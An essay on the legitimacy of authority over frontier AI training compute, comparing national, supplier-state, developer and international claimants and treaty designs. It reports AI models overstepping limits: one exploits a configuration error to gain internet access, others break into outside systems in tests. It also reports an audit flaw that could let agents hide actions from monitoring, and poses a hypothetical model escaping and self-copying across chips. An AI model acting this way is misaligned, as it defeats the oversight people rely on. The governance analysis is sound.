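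A month later, an OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. The company paused training of its most capable models, then had teams of AI agents look for ways out of its restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in software the company used, and OpenAI fixed them. Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, as The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports. OpenAI did not announce the restart until 23 October, so the public could not question the decision before it took effect.

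Anthropic's models had also broken into outside organisations' systems during tests. On 31 August the company announced that it had halted external tests of hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks, for several weeks. Anthropic could therefore stop one kind of training while continuing others. A law that regulated only the total FLOP in a training run could not distinguish between them.

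The pauses show that developers will sometimes give up valuable time for safety and can stop within days. But each came after a model had gone beyond its limits or a test result had caused alarm, and the company that wanted to resume also decided when it was safe to do so.

Many people in the industry do not think voluntary pauses are enough. More than 1,000 technology employees signed a petition calling on the United States government to support a coordinated slowdown of the most advanced AI development. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in August that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime", according to The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning*. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for developers to control the pace of new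 models. Altman and Elon Musk supported him. If no company can safely slow down until the others do, leaving each owner to authorise its own runs will not produce the pace that the companies' leaders say they want.

### The White House Accord

The Trump administration responded with an agreement that leaves authority with the companies. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic and xAI and with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* sets out four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

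- internal controls that monitor models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, including whether they gain access to other systems in unintended ways
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and that the company fixes any problems
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor

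The two-page accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The accord states that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

On 3 December the companies met officials and agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the end of January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These dates make it easier to notice if a company does nothing, but the agreement still has no penalty for missing them.

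None of the accord's four layers requires a company to stop a training run, whatever its auditor finds, or to publish the findings. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle did not sign, although they are among the five companies that own most of the world's AI compute. The accord therefore leaves developers to supervise themselves and gives the largest cloud companies no role in checking their customers.

### Who judges the owner?

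The main objection to private authority is that the owner decides whether its own computing run may go ahead, while outsiders bear much of the risk. Even honest managers will find it easier to believe that a run is safe when their company has spent billions of dollars preparing for it. Supporters of private authority answer that audits, liability and competition can correct this bias without a government licence.

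An auditor can find problems that a company has missed. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that assess AI safety, reviewed OpenAI's internal system in a pilot project in 2026. They found several vulnerabilities, including one that AI agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the repairs when they reported in October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

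The accord would make such reviews routine, but it names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes. A company could choose a lenient auditor and decide how much to show it. Companies choose their financial auditors too, but American law requires public companies to have an audit, sets standards for it and lets a regulator inspect the auditors. An AI audit with the same legal support would answer the objection much better, though the owner would no longer be the only authority.

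Liability makes owners pay for the harm they cause. Hugging Face, for example, could identify who had attacked it and calculate the cost of its repairs. A developer that expected to pay such costs would have a reason to prevent them, and an insurer might inspect its safeguards before agreeing to cover it. Liability works less well for disasters that would cost more than any company could pay. Private insurers would not cover the worst accidents at American nuclear plants, so Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. The Act required operators to carry insurance and capped their liability, but they still needed a licence.

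Competition protects customers better than it protects bystanders. A bank that distrusts one cloud company can move to another, and a provider that disconnects people unfairly may lose business. But the bank may stay with a provider that also serves a reckless developer. Competition also hurts a company that pauses development while its rivals continue, which is the problem Anthropic cited when it changed its policy.

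The market for large amounts of compute is also concentrated. Competition authorities in the United States and the United Kingdom had already begun to examine the ties between cloud companies and AI developers when Heim and colleagues proposed their duties. Heim and colleagues expected the duties to have little effect on competition, because they would cover only very large customers and the few providers able to serve them. But those customers have the fewest alternatives. A start-up that needs 50,000 chips may find only a handful of companies able to supply them, some of which sell competing models. If one refuses on safety grounds, the start-up may be unable to tell whether the company was protecting the public or its own market share. The start-up would need a published standard and an independent body to hear its appeal, and private ownership does not guarantee either.

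## The case for an international authority

A dangerous model can harm people who have no vote in the country where it was trained. This weakens every state's claim to authorise training, including the host state's. Supporters of an international authority conclude that no single state may authorise a training run that could cause such harm, because it would be accepting a risk on behalf of people who never gave it that power.

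Governments also have a selfish reason to want a common authority, because none can keep its people safe by restraining only its own developers. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They estimate that if China paused too, but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years. The four researchers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants governments to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task.

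A world authority is justified only if the possible harm is so large that compensation afterwards would be useless. Harm that crosses borders is not enough by itself, since coal-fired power stations in one country affect the climate of all the others and no international body licenses them. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38 per cent of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at all tasks. These are opinions about a system that nobody had built, and they support special treatment for the few training runs that might lead to such a system, but not international control of ordinary ones.

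Someone who accepts the danger may still doubt that a treaty is the answer. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) concludes that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, defends its claims about the danger much more fully than its claims that a treaty is the best way to avert the catastrophe and that governments must adopt one now.

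### Four designs

Proposals for an international authority differ most in how much they leave to national governments.

| Design | Who decides | By what vote | Threshold | What happens to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectorate | National regulators approve runs; an agency checks the regulation | Not specified | About 10²⁶ FLOP, rising over time | Members withhold the most advanced AI chips |
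| Treaty cap | A council of the United States and China, with a technical body under it | Consensus; each country has a veto | Ban above 10²⁴ FLOP; approval needed above 10²² | No chips or chipmaking equipment; sanctions; force as a last resort |
| Joint laboratory | The laboratory, for its own research; members ban large runs elsewhere | Not specified | 10²⁴ FLOP suggested | Export controls on chips, chip designs and equipment |
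| Approval through hardware | The governments that hold the digital keys | All of them, or an agreed number | None fixed | Controlled chips will not start a large run without approval |

#### An inspectorate for national rules

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that national regulators decide whether to permit each run. An International AI Agency would set common safety standards and check that countries applied them. It would start by comparing companies' published documents with their promises, and might eventually inspect data centres. Under a linked Secure Chips Agreement, members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any country that did not meet the agency's standards. A country could regain access by improving its rules.

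In 2023 Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a similar body that would certify whole jurisdictions, whereas Belfield's agency would also look at individual companies and facilities. Under the Trager proposal, members would add pressure by refusing to import goods made with AI from uncertified countries.

Both schemes target what Belfield calls a "compute haven", a country that attracts developers with lax rules as a tax haven attracts money. Withholding chips would hurt such a country quickly, because stockpiled chips go out of date within a few years. The scheme would need active help from only a few places, chiefly the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.

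Belfield does not say how the agency would vote on whether a country complied, though that vote would decide who got chips. The agency also could not stop a run that a compliant country had approved, even if its neighbours were alarmed. Belfield expects American allies to join but not China, because of general hostility, Chinese anger at the chip controls and Western fear of espionage. China would then have no part in writing the standards, and its own chip industry would give it some freedom to ignore them.

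#### A treaty that caps training

MIRI's draft would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. It would bar parties from allowing any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the European Union's threshold and about one five-hundredth of the estimate for Grok 4. DeepSeek's V3 used roughly three times the limit. Further training of existing models would have a lower limit of 10²³ FLOP.

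For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer would have to submit its code and data in advance. An American inspector and a Chinese inspector at the data centre would each have to approve the run in writing. A university in Lyon that wanted to use 5 × 10²² FLOP would therefore need permission from two foreign governments.

Parties would have 120 days to move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into a declared site and register its location and chips. They would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues calculate that, running at half their 8-bit speed, these chips would take about a week to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to perform 10²⁴, so a developer with a small unregistered cluster would struggle to complete a forbidden run.

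The two-member Executive Council would act only by consensus, and either member could veto the technical body's decisions. In an emergency, the body's director-general could change the thresholds immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. Other parties could suggest amendments, but the council would not have to adopt them.

The draft also restricts research into better training methods and more efficient chips. Scher and colleagues dislike this but think it unavoidable, because more efficient training would soon undermine a cap that covered only computation. They acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had proposed a similar moratorium two years earlier.

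#### One laboratory for the world

A ban could also include a single exception. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a joint laboratory that would be the only body allowed to train models above a set amount of computation, with a suggested limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. Member governments would order cloud companies to block larger runs by anyone else. The laboratory would begin with models about as capable as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and build more capable ones only after proving these safe. All members would share the benefits, such as new medicines, but only vetted scientists would see the most advanced research.

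This would spare governments from having to choose between racing to develop advanced AI and giving it up. *Taking control* (2023), which pairs the laboratory with a global cap, claims that the arrangement would give the world "democratic oversight" of powerful systems. That claim is hard to assess because Hausenloy and colleagues do not say who would appoint the directors or how members would vote. The laboratory would also judge the safety of its own work, as private developers do now, and no outside competitor could show that a safer method existed. Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that centralised research could be slow and suggest a network of up to nine laboratories as an alternative, though it would be somewhat less secure.

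#### Several keys to one chip

Chipmakers could design chips that need permission to run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a design by the researcher James Petrie in which thousands of small circuits on a chip each check a digital licence and count down an allowance of computation. Ten thousand of these circuits would use less than 1 per cent of an H100's transistors.

Petrie's design covers how a chip would recognise a licence, but governments would still have to agree on who could issue one. Under what Belfield calls multiparty control, the chips would start a frontier run only after every party had approved it with a cryptographic signature, so each party would have a veto. The same kind of cryptography can also work with fewer signatures. If five governments held keys and any three signatures were enough, it would take three governments to block a run.

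The hardware would enforce whatever voting rule the governments chose, with no need for a court or an inspector. A country outside the group could not use the controlled chips for a large run without the members' consent, but it could still use older chips or make its own. Nobody has built a working chip of this kind. By one estimate, the technology would take between 18 months and four years to develop, and four more years to reach enough chips.

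### How far the nuclear precedents go

Designers of these bodies borrow heavily from the control of nuclear technology, where governments tried several arrangements with very different results.

The closest precedent for the joint laboratory is the Baruch Plan. In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority own or manage all atomic work that could lead to weapons, and license and inspect the rest. No permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls worked, but the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. The two sides never agreed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

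A similar problem of timing would arise with AI. A country in the lead will not want to stop until it can check on its rivals, and the rivals will suspect that the checks are meant to preserve the lead. The comparison is otherwise poor, because in 1946 one government held every atomic bomb and so had something definite to offer in return for controls. Today private companies in at least two countries train advanced models, and they would lose a large commercial market if an international body took over their work.

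The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, has the more modest task of promoting peaceful nuclear energy and checking that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. National regulators license the power stations, and the agency cannot forbid a country to build one. It is therefore a good precedent for Belfield's inspectorate but not for a body that approves individual training runs. The IAEA also shows that inspection can grow slowly. Its first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and its model inspection agreement came in the early 1970s. By 2024 it had 178 member states.

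By 2023 the United Nations secretary-general, António Guterres, supported creating an agency for AI similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Critics replied that governments disagree about the danger of AI, that software is harder to inspect than uranium, and that the IAEA had itself failed. Belfield answers that safety tests will provide evidence of danger, that frontier training needs huge and visible equipment, and that most assessments judge the IAEA a success. The point about equipment is convincing for the largest training runs. The hope that evidence would bring agreement is less convincing, because tests and accidents since 2024 have revealed more about the dangers without leading governments to agree on a limit.

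Scher and colleagues say their Executive Council emulates the IAEA's board of governors, but the resemblance is slight. The IAEA's board has 35 members and takes most decisions by majority, while their council has two members, each with a veto. This is more like the missile treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union, which limited only the countries that signed them.

Belfield's chip agreement is modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970 and has 191 parties. Its parties may export nuclear material to states without nuclear weapons only under IAEA safeguards. AI chip suppliers may find such a rule easier to apply than nuclear suppliers do, because there are fewer of them. Many steps in making an AI chip depend on one to three companies, while each dual-use item on the nuclear suppliers' list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

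The NPT recognises five states as nuclear powers and forbids its other members to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, it promises those members access to peaceful nuclear technology and commits all parties to negotiate on disarmament. Critics have long called this division unfair, and Belfield accepts that a chip agreement would attract the same complaint from countries such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty and built nuclear weapons, while North Korea joined, left and then tested one. Scher and colleagues consider a single superintelligence as dangerous as a large-scale nuclear war, so by their reasoning even one such exception would be unacceptable.

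### By what right could members stop an outsider?

A treaty binds only the states that consent to it, as the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties expressly states. No design for an international authority can change this rule. If Brazil stayed out of a treaty capping training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP, neither Brazil nor a Brazilian company that exceeded the cap would violate the treaty.

Members can still refuse to sell chips to an outsider such as Brazil, since this requires no authority over it. Belfield's scheme relies on this freedom, and MIRI's draft starts from it. Scher and colleagues would let non-members rent monitored chips in member countries, though they say members could prohibit that too. Refusal stops working once the outsider has enough chips of its own.

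Some governments may consent to the authority without signing the treaty. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, but few governments recognise it as a state, so it could not easily join a treaty that included China. Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's nuclear arrangements. Taiwan is not a party to the NPT but considers itself bound by the treaty's principles, and it admits IAEA inspectors under an agreement with the agency and the United States.

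The United Nations Security Council could impose a limit on a state that refused one. UN members have agreed in the Charter to carry out the council's decisions, so it does not need their consent to each new rule. In 2004 it ordered every state to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists and other private groups. In 2006 it imposed sanctions on North Korea, which had already left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States, China, Russia, France and the United Kingdom can each veto such decisions, so the council could act against Brazil but not against the countries where most frontier training takes place.

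Customary law, which binds states without a treaty, offers another argument. In the *Trail Smelter* arbitration, a tribunal held in 1941 that Canada was responsible for fumes from a smelter in British Columbia that damaged farms in the United States. It said that no state may use its territory in a way that causes serious injury in another's. This principle is a good answer to the claim that a training run concerns only the host country. But the tribunal required clear and convincing evidence of injury, and the smelter had already caused damage, whereas nobody can show before a training run what harm will follow. The ruling also did not entitle the United States to close the smelter on its own.

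MIRI's draft goes further and lets members take "Protective Actions" against a state that is trying to build superintelligence, whether or not that state has signed. It justifies these actions as self-defence, on the ground that superintelligence anywhere would threaten every party. However, the UN Charter's article on self-defence refers to an armed attack, and a training run is not an armed attack. Members would normally try sanctions and an appeal to the Security Council first, but the actions could include sabotage and, as a last resort, military attack.

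The draft also presumes that anyone who exceeds its training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and none had caused a catastrophe. A non-member that trained another such model would be presumed to be trying to build superintelligence. Parties may agree to assume this about one another, but their agreement is not evidence of what a non-member intends.

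Members would find it hard to leave. A departing state would have to give 12 months' notice, compared with three months under the NPT, and during that time it would have to hand over or disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment. Scher and colleagues argue that this would make the remaining members less likely to attack the departing state. But a government that expected to lose its clusters if it left might choose not to join.

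### Two powers and everyone else

The case for an international authority rests on the interests of people who have no say in the decisions of American and Chinese developers. Most of them would still have no say under MIRI's draft, because other parties could neither block an increase in the limits that the United States and China had agreed on nor break a deadlock between the two.

Scher and colleagues reply that these two countries lead the field, that no agreement can work without both, and that a small council can react quickly. The council could also admit more members. This realistically describes how an agreement might begin, but it gives a better explanation of why other states would obey than of why they should. Scher and colleagues expect reluctant states to join partly because of the two powers' influence and, where necessary, economic sanctions.

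Other designs distribute power differently but do not solve the problem. In Belfield's allied agency, the United States would probably have the most influence and China would have none. An assembly with one vote per state would represent more of the people at risk, but the United States and China would be unlikely to submit their training runs to it. Supporters of a world authority must therefore choose between a body that represents the people it protects and one that the leading AI powers might join.

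### Talks without limits

No international body can yet authorise or forbid a training run. In September 2026, after a summit between President Trump and President Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (The Express Tribune, *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*, 2026). The two governments planned another exchange by November.

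These arrangements do not limit training or provide for verification or enforcement. The channel could still be useful if a model escaped and attacked computers in the other country, since a prompt explanation might persuade the victim that the other government had not attacked deliberately. Scher and colleagues would also begin with measures to build confidence and transparency before setting binding limits. But in November the United States issued its rule on remote access and China condemned it, so the two governments were in open dispute over access to chips within two months of agreeing to talk.

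Belfield hoped an inspectorate would grow out of cooperation between government institutes that test AI models. Ten countries and the European Union agreed to form a network of these institutes in 2024, but China was not among them.

The United Nations includes China and almost every other state. Its members adopted a Global Digital Compact in September 2024, and in August 2025 the General Assembly created two bodies based on it. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who summarise research on the technology's risks and benefits without prescribing policy. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting for governments and others, and the Assembly planned the first for Geneva in July 2026. Neither body covers military uses, and neither can inspect a data centre or refuse to authorise a computing run. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the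 panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against.

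## What would make authority over compute legitimate

The power to make people obey does not explain why they ought to, and the claimants disagree about what would.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) distinguishes three meanings of political authority. A government may be justified in giving orders and enforcing them. It may also have the power to create duties, so that people ought to do as it directs. In the fullest sense, it has a right to rule, and people wrong it by disobeying. For example, the United States may be justified in refusing to supply chips to a data centre that serves a foreign weapons laboratory, yet lack the power to create duties for the data centre's owner.

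Most philosophers think people have a reason to obey a legitimate authority's order because of who gave it, whether or not the order is a good one. If a law requires a licence for computing runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, a developer planning a run of 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP has a reason to apply even if it correctly believes the run is harmless. A theory of authority has to explain where that reason comes from.

### Consent

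John Locke argued in his *Second Treatise of Government* that people are naturally free and equal, so no adult is under another's command without agreeing to it. Consent works like a promise, but Locke denied that it could ever empower a government to "destroy, enslave, or designedly impoverish" its subjects.

Few people expressly agree to be governed. Locke answered that they can consent tacitly, for instance by living in a country and using its roads. David Hume compared such a person to a man carried aboard a ship who can leave only by jumping into the sea. The contemporary philosopher A. John Simmons accepts tacit consent only if everyone understands the act as consent, people know when and how to give it, and refusing would not harm them too much. These conditions rarely hold for citizens, so Simmons concludes that existing states lack authority over most of the people they govern.

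Companies that buy chips on stated terms come closer to real consent than citizens do. The companies may have no good alternative, but an agreement can bind people even when they make it to avoid something terrible, as a ceasefire binds the soldiers who agree to it.

This argument applies less easily to terms announced after the sale. The legal scholar Lea Brilmayer imagines a window washer who swings into a boardroom, proposes a meeting and asks for objections. The directors' silence does not commit them, because he had no standing to ask. A government that announces new terms for machines a foreigner already owns is in a similar position, unless it had prior authority over the machines, as the United States claims to have under its export law.

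Critics of consent theory object that it lets the reckless opt out, so a developer could escape every safety rule by rejecting them all. Functionalist theories avoid this by holding that a state may rule if its rule is necessary for something morality requires, such as protecting people from violence. Simmons replies with the case of a state that annexes part of its neighbour and governs it justly. Most people would still think the annexation wrong. The same doubt would arise if a powerful state took over the licensing of other countries' data centres and did it well.

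### Democratic authorisation

Citizens disagree about what safety and justice require, but they often need a single rule. Democratic theorists hold that the fair way to choose one is to give everyone an equal say. A person who then ignores the result treats their own judgement as worth more than everyone else's. This is why a developer that campaigned against a licensing law and lost should still obey it.

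The philosopher Thomas Christiano argues that equal respect should outweigh other demands of justice, including ones the majority has overridden, because people need to be able to see that their society treats them as equals. When they disagree about which policies are just, they can see this in a fair vote but not in the policies themselves. He also holds that a majority would have no authority to vote away a minority's basic equality.

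For compute, the harder problem is deciding who counts as "everyone", since foreigners exposed to the risk have no vote. A world parliament isn't a ready solution. Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, point out that the world has no political community used to debating common questions, and that many of the states a global federation would have to include are undemocratic. Lefkowitz (2016), in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, adds that people in different countries do not yet depend on one another so much that they need a common legal order to treat each other justly.

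### Raz's service conception

Raz, in *The Problem of Authority* (2006), asks how anyone could be justified in subjecting their will to another person's. His answer, the service conception, is that an authority is justified when people follow the reasons they already have better by obeying it than by judging each case themselves. The authority must base its orders on those reasons, and its orders then replace the person's own weighing of them, as a referee's decision replaces the players' opinions. Raz makes an exception where deciding for oneself is more important than deciding well, such as in choosing friends.

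A developer already has a reason not to endanger strangers. But its managers want their training run to go ahead, and they know only about their own company's accidents. A regulator that received confidential reports from every developer might judge the danger better, and managers who followed its decisions would then more reliably do what they already ought to do.

This argument justifies authority case by case. A regulator could have authority over a start-up with no safety staff, but none over a laboratory on a technical question that the laboratory understood better than the regulator did. In *Democratic Equality and Political Authority*, Viehoff accepts a similar conclusion about states in general and describes their law as having "authority gaps".

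Stephen Darwall objects that better judgement does not give anyone the standing to command. A client may make more money by following a financial adviser, but the adviser cannot demand obedience. In *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption* (Darwall, 2011), he argues that Raz's test supplies "reasons of the wrong kind". In Christiano's example, George opposes the Nazis but agrees to run one of their weapons factories because his incompetence will slow production. He serves his own aims best by following his supervisors' orders, so by Raz's test the Nazis seem to have authority over him.

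Others say Raz's theory misses what is distinctive about democracy. Hershovitz argues in *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* that the test does not identify when a democratic government is legitimate. Rondel (2012) argues in *Raz on Authority and Democracy* that democratic authority cannot rest on sound results alone. Raz replied to Darwall that a person can have a duty to follow an order without owing that duty to whoever gave it. This may defend the claim that the duty exists, but it does not explain why the person giving the order has a right to give it.

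### A standard for international bodies

Buchanan and Keohane wanted a test of legitimacy for bodies such as the World Trade Organization (WTO) and the Security Council, which make rules without being governments. They argue that the agreement of states is not enough to make such a body legitimate. Many governments violate their own people's rights, so their consent cannot confer legitimacy. A weak democracy may also have little real choice about joining the WTO, because staying out would do it too much harm. Malaysia is in much the same position when it needs American chips.

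They propose four conditions:

- **Consent:** democratic states that respect their citizens' rights continue to agree to the institution.
- **Minimal moral acceptability:** it does not persistently violate basic human rights.
- **Comparative benefit:** it provides something states could not otherwise get, and no feasible alternative would do much better.
- **Institutional integrity:** its conduct matches its own rules and stated goals.

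An institution's claim grows stronger the more of the last three conditions it meets and the more fully it meets them. Buchanan and Keohane also require that outsiders be able to obtain information and challenge the institution's goals, including whom it answers to. The World Bank, for example, has long been accountable, but mainly to its largest donors. Buchanan and Keohane compare an institution that withholds information to a used-car seller who refuses to let a mechanic look at the car. The buyer can reasonably assume the worst, and outsiders could do the same about a developer that kept auditors out.

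The standard gives no exact way to weigh its conditions against one another, and its reliance on democracies is a problem for governing compute. Because China is not a democracy, its agreement would add nothing to a training treaty's legitimacy under the consent condition, but a treaty without China might achieve too little to pass the test of comparative benefit. Buchanan and Keohane also had weaker bodies in mind, which generally do not use force. An authority that could order the sabotage of a data centre, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would allow, would need a stronger justification than those bodies do.

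### Five questions for the five claimants

None of these theories is convincing alone, but each identifies something people could reasonably complain about if it were missing. They lead to five questions about authority over compute.

1. **Law:** Did a law already in force give this body the power it is using?
2. **Voice:** Do the people it binds, and the people exposed to the risk, have a say?
3. **Competence:** Does it judge the risk better than those it commands would?
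4. **Contestation:** Can an outsider learn its reasons and get a decision changed?
5. **Impartiality:** Does it apply the same rule to itself and its friends as to others?

| Claimant | Law | Voice | Competence | Contestation | Impartiality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National government | Strong under a new statute; doubtful under stretched older ones | Citizens vote; foreigners at risk do not | Can compel reports, but relies on developers for most facts | Good if the statute allows appeals | Tempted to favour national companies and its own military |
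| Supplier state | Strong for new exports; disputed for chips already abroad | Its own voters only | Can trace sales; knows less about use | Public comments; limited review in court | Weak: easier terms for its own companies |
| Host state | Strong on its own territory | Residents, if the government answers to them | Often does not know who the users are | Local courts, where independent | Gains taxes and jobs by approving |
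| Owners and developers | Strong over their property; none over other people | Shareholders and customers | Best technical knowledge | Only what contracts or audits provide | Judge their own projects |
| International authority | None until states agree to it | Depends on the voting rule | Untested | Depends on the treaty | Possible, but leading powers may exempt themselves |

Adding up the cells would be a mistake, because a failure on one question can matter more for some powers than for others. Three of them need closer argument.

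#### A legislature that gives foreigners no voice

A national licensing law can meet every standard of domestic democracy without taking foreigners into account. Buchanan and Keohane regard this as a general flaw of democracies.

The flaw is much more serious when a government permits a run than when it forbids one. If Congress refuses a licence, people in Indonesia may miss a benefit, such as a medicine the model would have helped find, but they had no right to have the model built. If Congress grants the licence, it accepts a danger on their behalf. A legislature can therefore claim authority to stop a dangerous run without consulting foreigners, but when it permits one, it settles the matter only between the developer and its own public.

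Defenders of national authority can point out that governments routinely approve risky things, including airliners that fly over other countries, but those countries have agreed to common aviation standards and can close their airspace. A licensing law could give people abroad some protection by requiring officials to count foreign deaths equally when they assess a danger, and by letting foreign governments comment before approval. Neither measure would give people abroad a vote, but both would make them harder to ignore.

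#### A supplier state that exempts its own companies

Buchanan and Keohane's integrity condition applies to the November 2026 rule, which exempts American companies from a licence that Malaysian companies need. One of their examples is the International Monetary Fund, which in the 1990s relaxed its lending conditions for countries with powerful patrons.

The security rationale for the exemption is that American courts can punish an American parent company. If the aim is to ensure that someone can check and punish the operator, a Malaysian company that accepted the same monthly reports, outside inspections and a penalty enforceable in an American court should get the same exemption. The rule already lets approved recipients in the United Arab Emirates buy without a licence, so officials can choose to trust foreign companies. Until Malaysian companies have a similar route, the exemption looks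 more like protection for American cloud companies.

To claim that foreign operators have a duty to obey its rules on compute, the United States has to offer them rules they could accept without being American. An American official might answer that a state protecting its own people does not have to be impartial. That is a reasonable defence of refusing to sell chips, but it only establishes a seller's freedom to refuse, and a Malaysian operator that gets chips elsewhere has no duty to obey the United States.

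#### A capable developer that no one elected

The developer bases its claim to authority on competence. Darwall's adviser shows why competence is not enough. A developer that understands the risk better than the public may deserve to be believed about how large the risk is without having any right to decide whether the public should bear it.

Raz makes an exception for matters that people should decide for themselves, even if someone else would decide more wisely. People may reasonably think that whether to accept a chance of catastrophe is such a matter, even if a company would make the wiser decision. A company's engineering skill also doesn't remove its interest in finishing what it has paid for.

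For most computing, it is enough for a developer to reply that it isn't commanding anyone, only using its own machines. That reply fails for a run that puts others in serious danger, just as owning a field does not entitle a farmer to store explosives beside a school.

### May an imperfect authority bind in an emergency?

Suppose a model escapes from a test and starts copying itself onto rented chips in six countries. Operators have to disconnect the affected machines at about the same time, because any machine left running could restore the copies elsewhere. No treaty specifies who should give the order. The United States Commerce Department, which has records of many of the chips, tells every operator to shut down for 72 hours. It has no clear legal power over some of these operators, and their governments had no part in the decision.

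The argument for obeying is that someone has to choose the time, and the operators will do better with one imperfect coordinator than with none. Raz thought the ability to secure coordination was a major source of political authority, perhaps the main one. Buchanan and Keohane allow that in extraordinary circumstances an institution can be legitimate even if it fails one or two of their conditions. This requires that there is no feasible alternative, that the outcome without the institution would be grim enough, and that there is reason to believe it has the resources and political will to correct its faults.

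The shutdown would fail if every small operator, such as one with only 50 chips, decided that its own machines could not make a difference. Some philosophers therefore hold that people must do their part in an urgently necessary scheme even when no single contribution matters.

Opponents accept that the operators should disconnect but deny that this gives the Commerce Department authority. They argue that the reason to disconnect is the danger, and that operators need the announcement only to know when to act. On this view, an operator that learned the model had never reached its machines could switch them back on without wronging anyone, and it would have no duty to follow the department's next order.

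Critics also ask why the operators should follow Washington. Simmons makes a similar objection to functionalist theories: a duty to support just institutions does not by itself determine which one to support. If Beijing ordered a shutdown at a different hour, the emergency would still require someone to coordinate, but that would not settle which government should do it. A government might also exaggerate a danger to gain power, and a company may not get a hearing before the government acts, as Anthropic found in June 2026.

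The case for binding force is strong when the order is to stop, the danger is immediate and one coordinator is already in the best position to act. It is reasonable to treat such an order as binding for its short duration, because waiting for each operator to check the evidence would defeat its purpose. The objections limit what the coordinator may do. Urgency would not justify an order that gave the chips to the coordinator's own companies, or one that continued once other governments had time to meet. The coordinator should also publish its evidence afterwards and compensate operators it stopped by mistake.

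A race towards superintelligence that lasts for years is a different kind of emergency, because there is time to give other countries a vote and an appeal. Supporters of a treaty can still say that the outcome without one would be grim and that no alternative is available. But the draft treaty would not require its two-member council to offer a vote or an appeal, which makes it hard to meet Buchanan and Keohane's requirement of a will to correct the fault.

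### Whom does the public trust?

Surveys measure legitimacy in the sociologist Max Weber's descriptive sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* explains that this sense concerns what people believe about an authority, whatever its actual merits. A popular authority can still be unjustified, but beliefs affect whether an authority can work. Buchanan and Keohane expect international institutions to thrive only if democratic publics see them as legitimate.

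The Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) covered more than 28,000 adults in 25 countries. Interviewers asked how much people trusted their own country, the European Union, the United States and China to regulate the use of AI effectively. In the median country, 55 per cent trusted their own country, 53 per cent the European Union, 37 per cent the United States and 27 per cent China.

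For *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Pew surveyed 5,410 American adults in August 2024. Of these, 62 per cent had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59 per cent had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use it responsibly.

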